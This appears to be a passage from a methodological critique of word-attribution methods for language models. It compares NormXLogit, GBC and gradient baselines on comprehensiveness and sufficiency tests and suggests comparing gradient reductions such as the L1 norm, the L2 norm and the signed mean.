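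NormXLogit has higher comprehensiveness than all three gradient baselines on LLaMA 2, but part of its lead may come from using a signed score, which has an advantage over an L1 norm when the test deletes the top-ranked words. Adding the dot product and signed integrated gradients as baselines would show how much of the lead remains.

Its sufficiency results are also weaker. It does worse than a random order on MultiNLI and worse than all three gradient baselines on QNLI. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the words it selects matter mainly in combination with their context, which this test removes.

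As in the translation test, the embedding norm does suspiciously well on SST2, where it beats every gradient baseline on both measures. This may be because deleting rare words damages a short sentence more than deleting common ones, whether or not the model relied on the rare words for its original decision.

Neither study compares the L1 norm with the L2 norm or the signed mean. GBC includes a signed score but applies it to generated text, while NormXLogit tests a classifier but reduces every gradient with the L1 norm. The BERT results for the signed mean can't be assumed to hold for Llama models, because these use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. A direct comparison would take little extra computation, since anyone who repeats the LLaMA 2 experiment could compute all the reductions from the same gradients.
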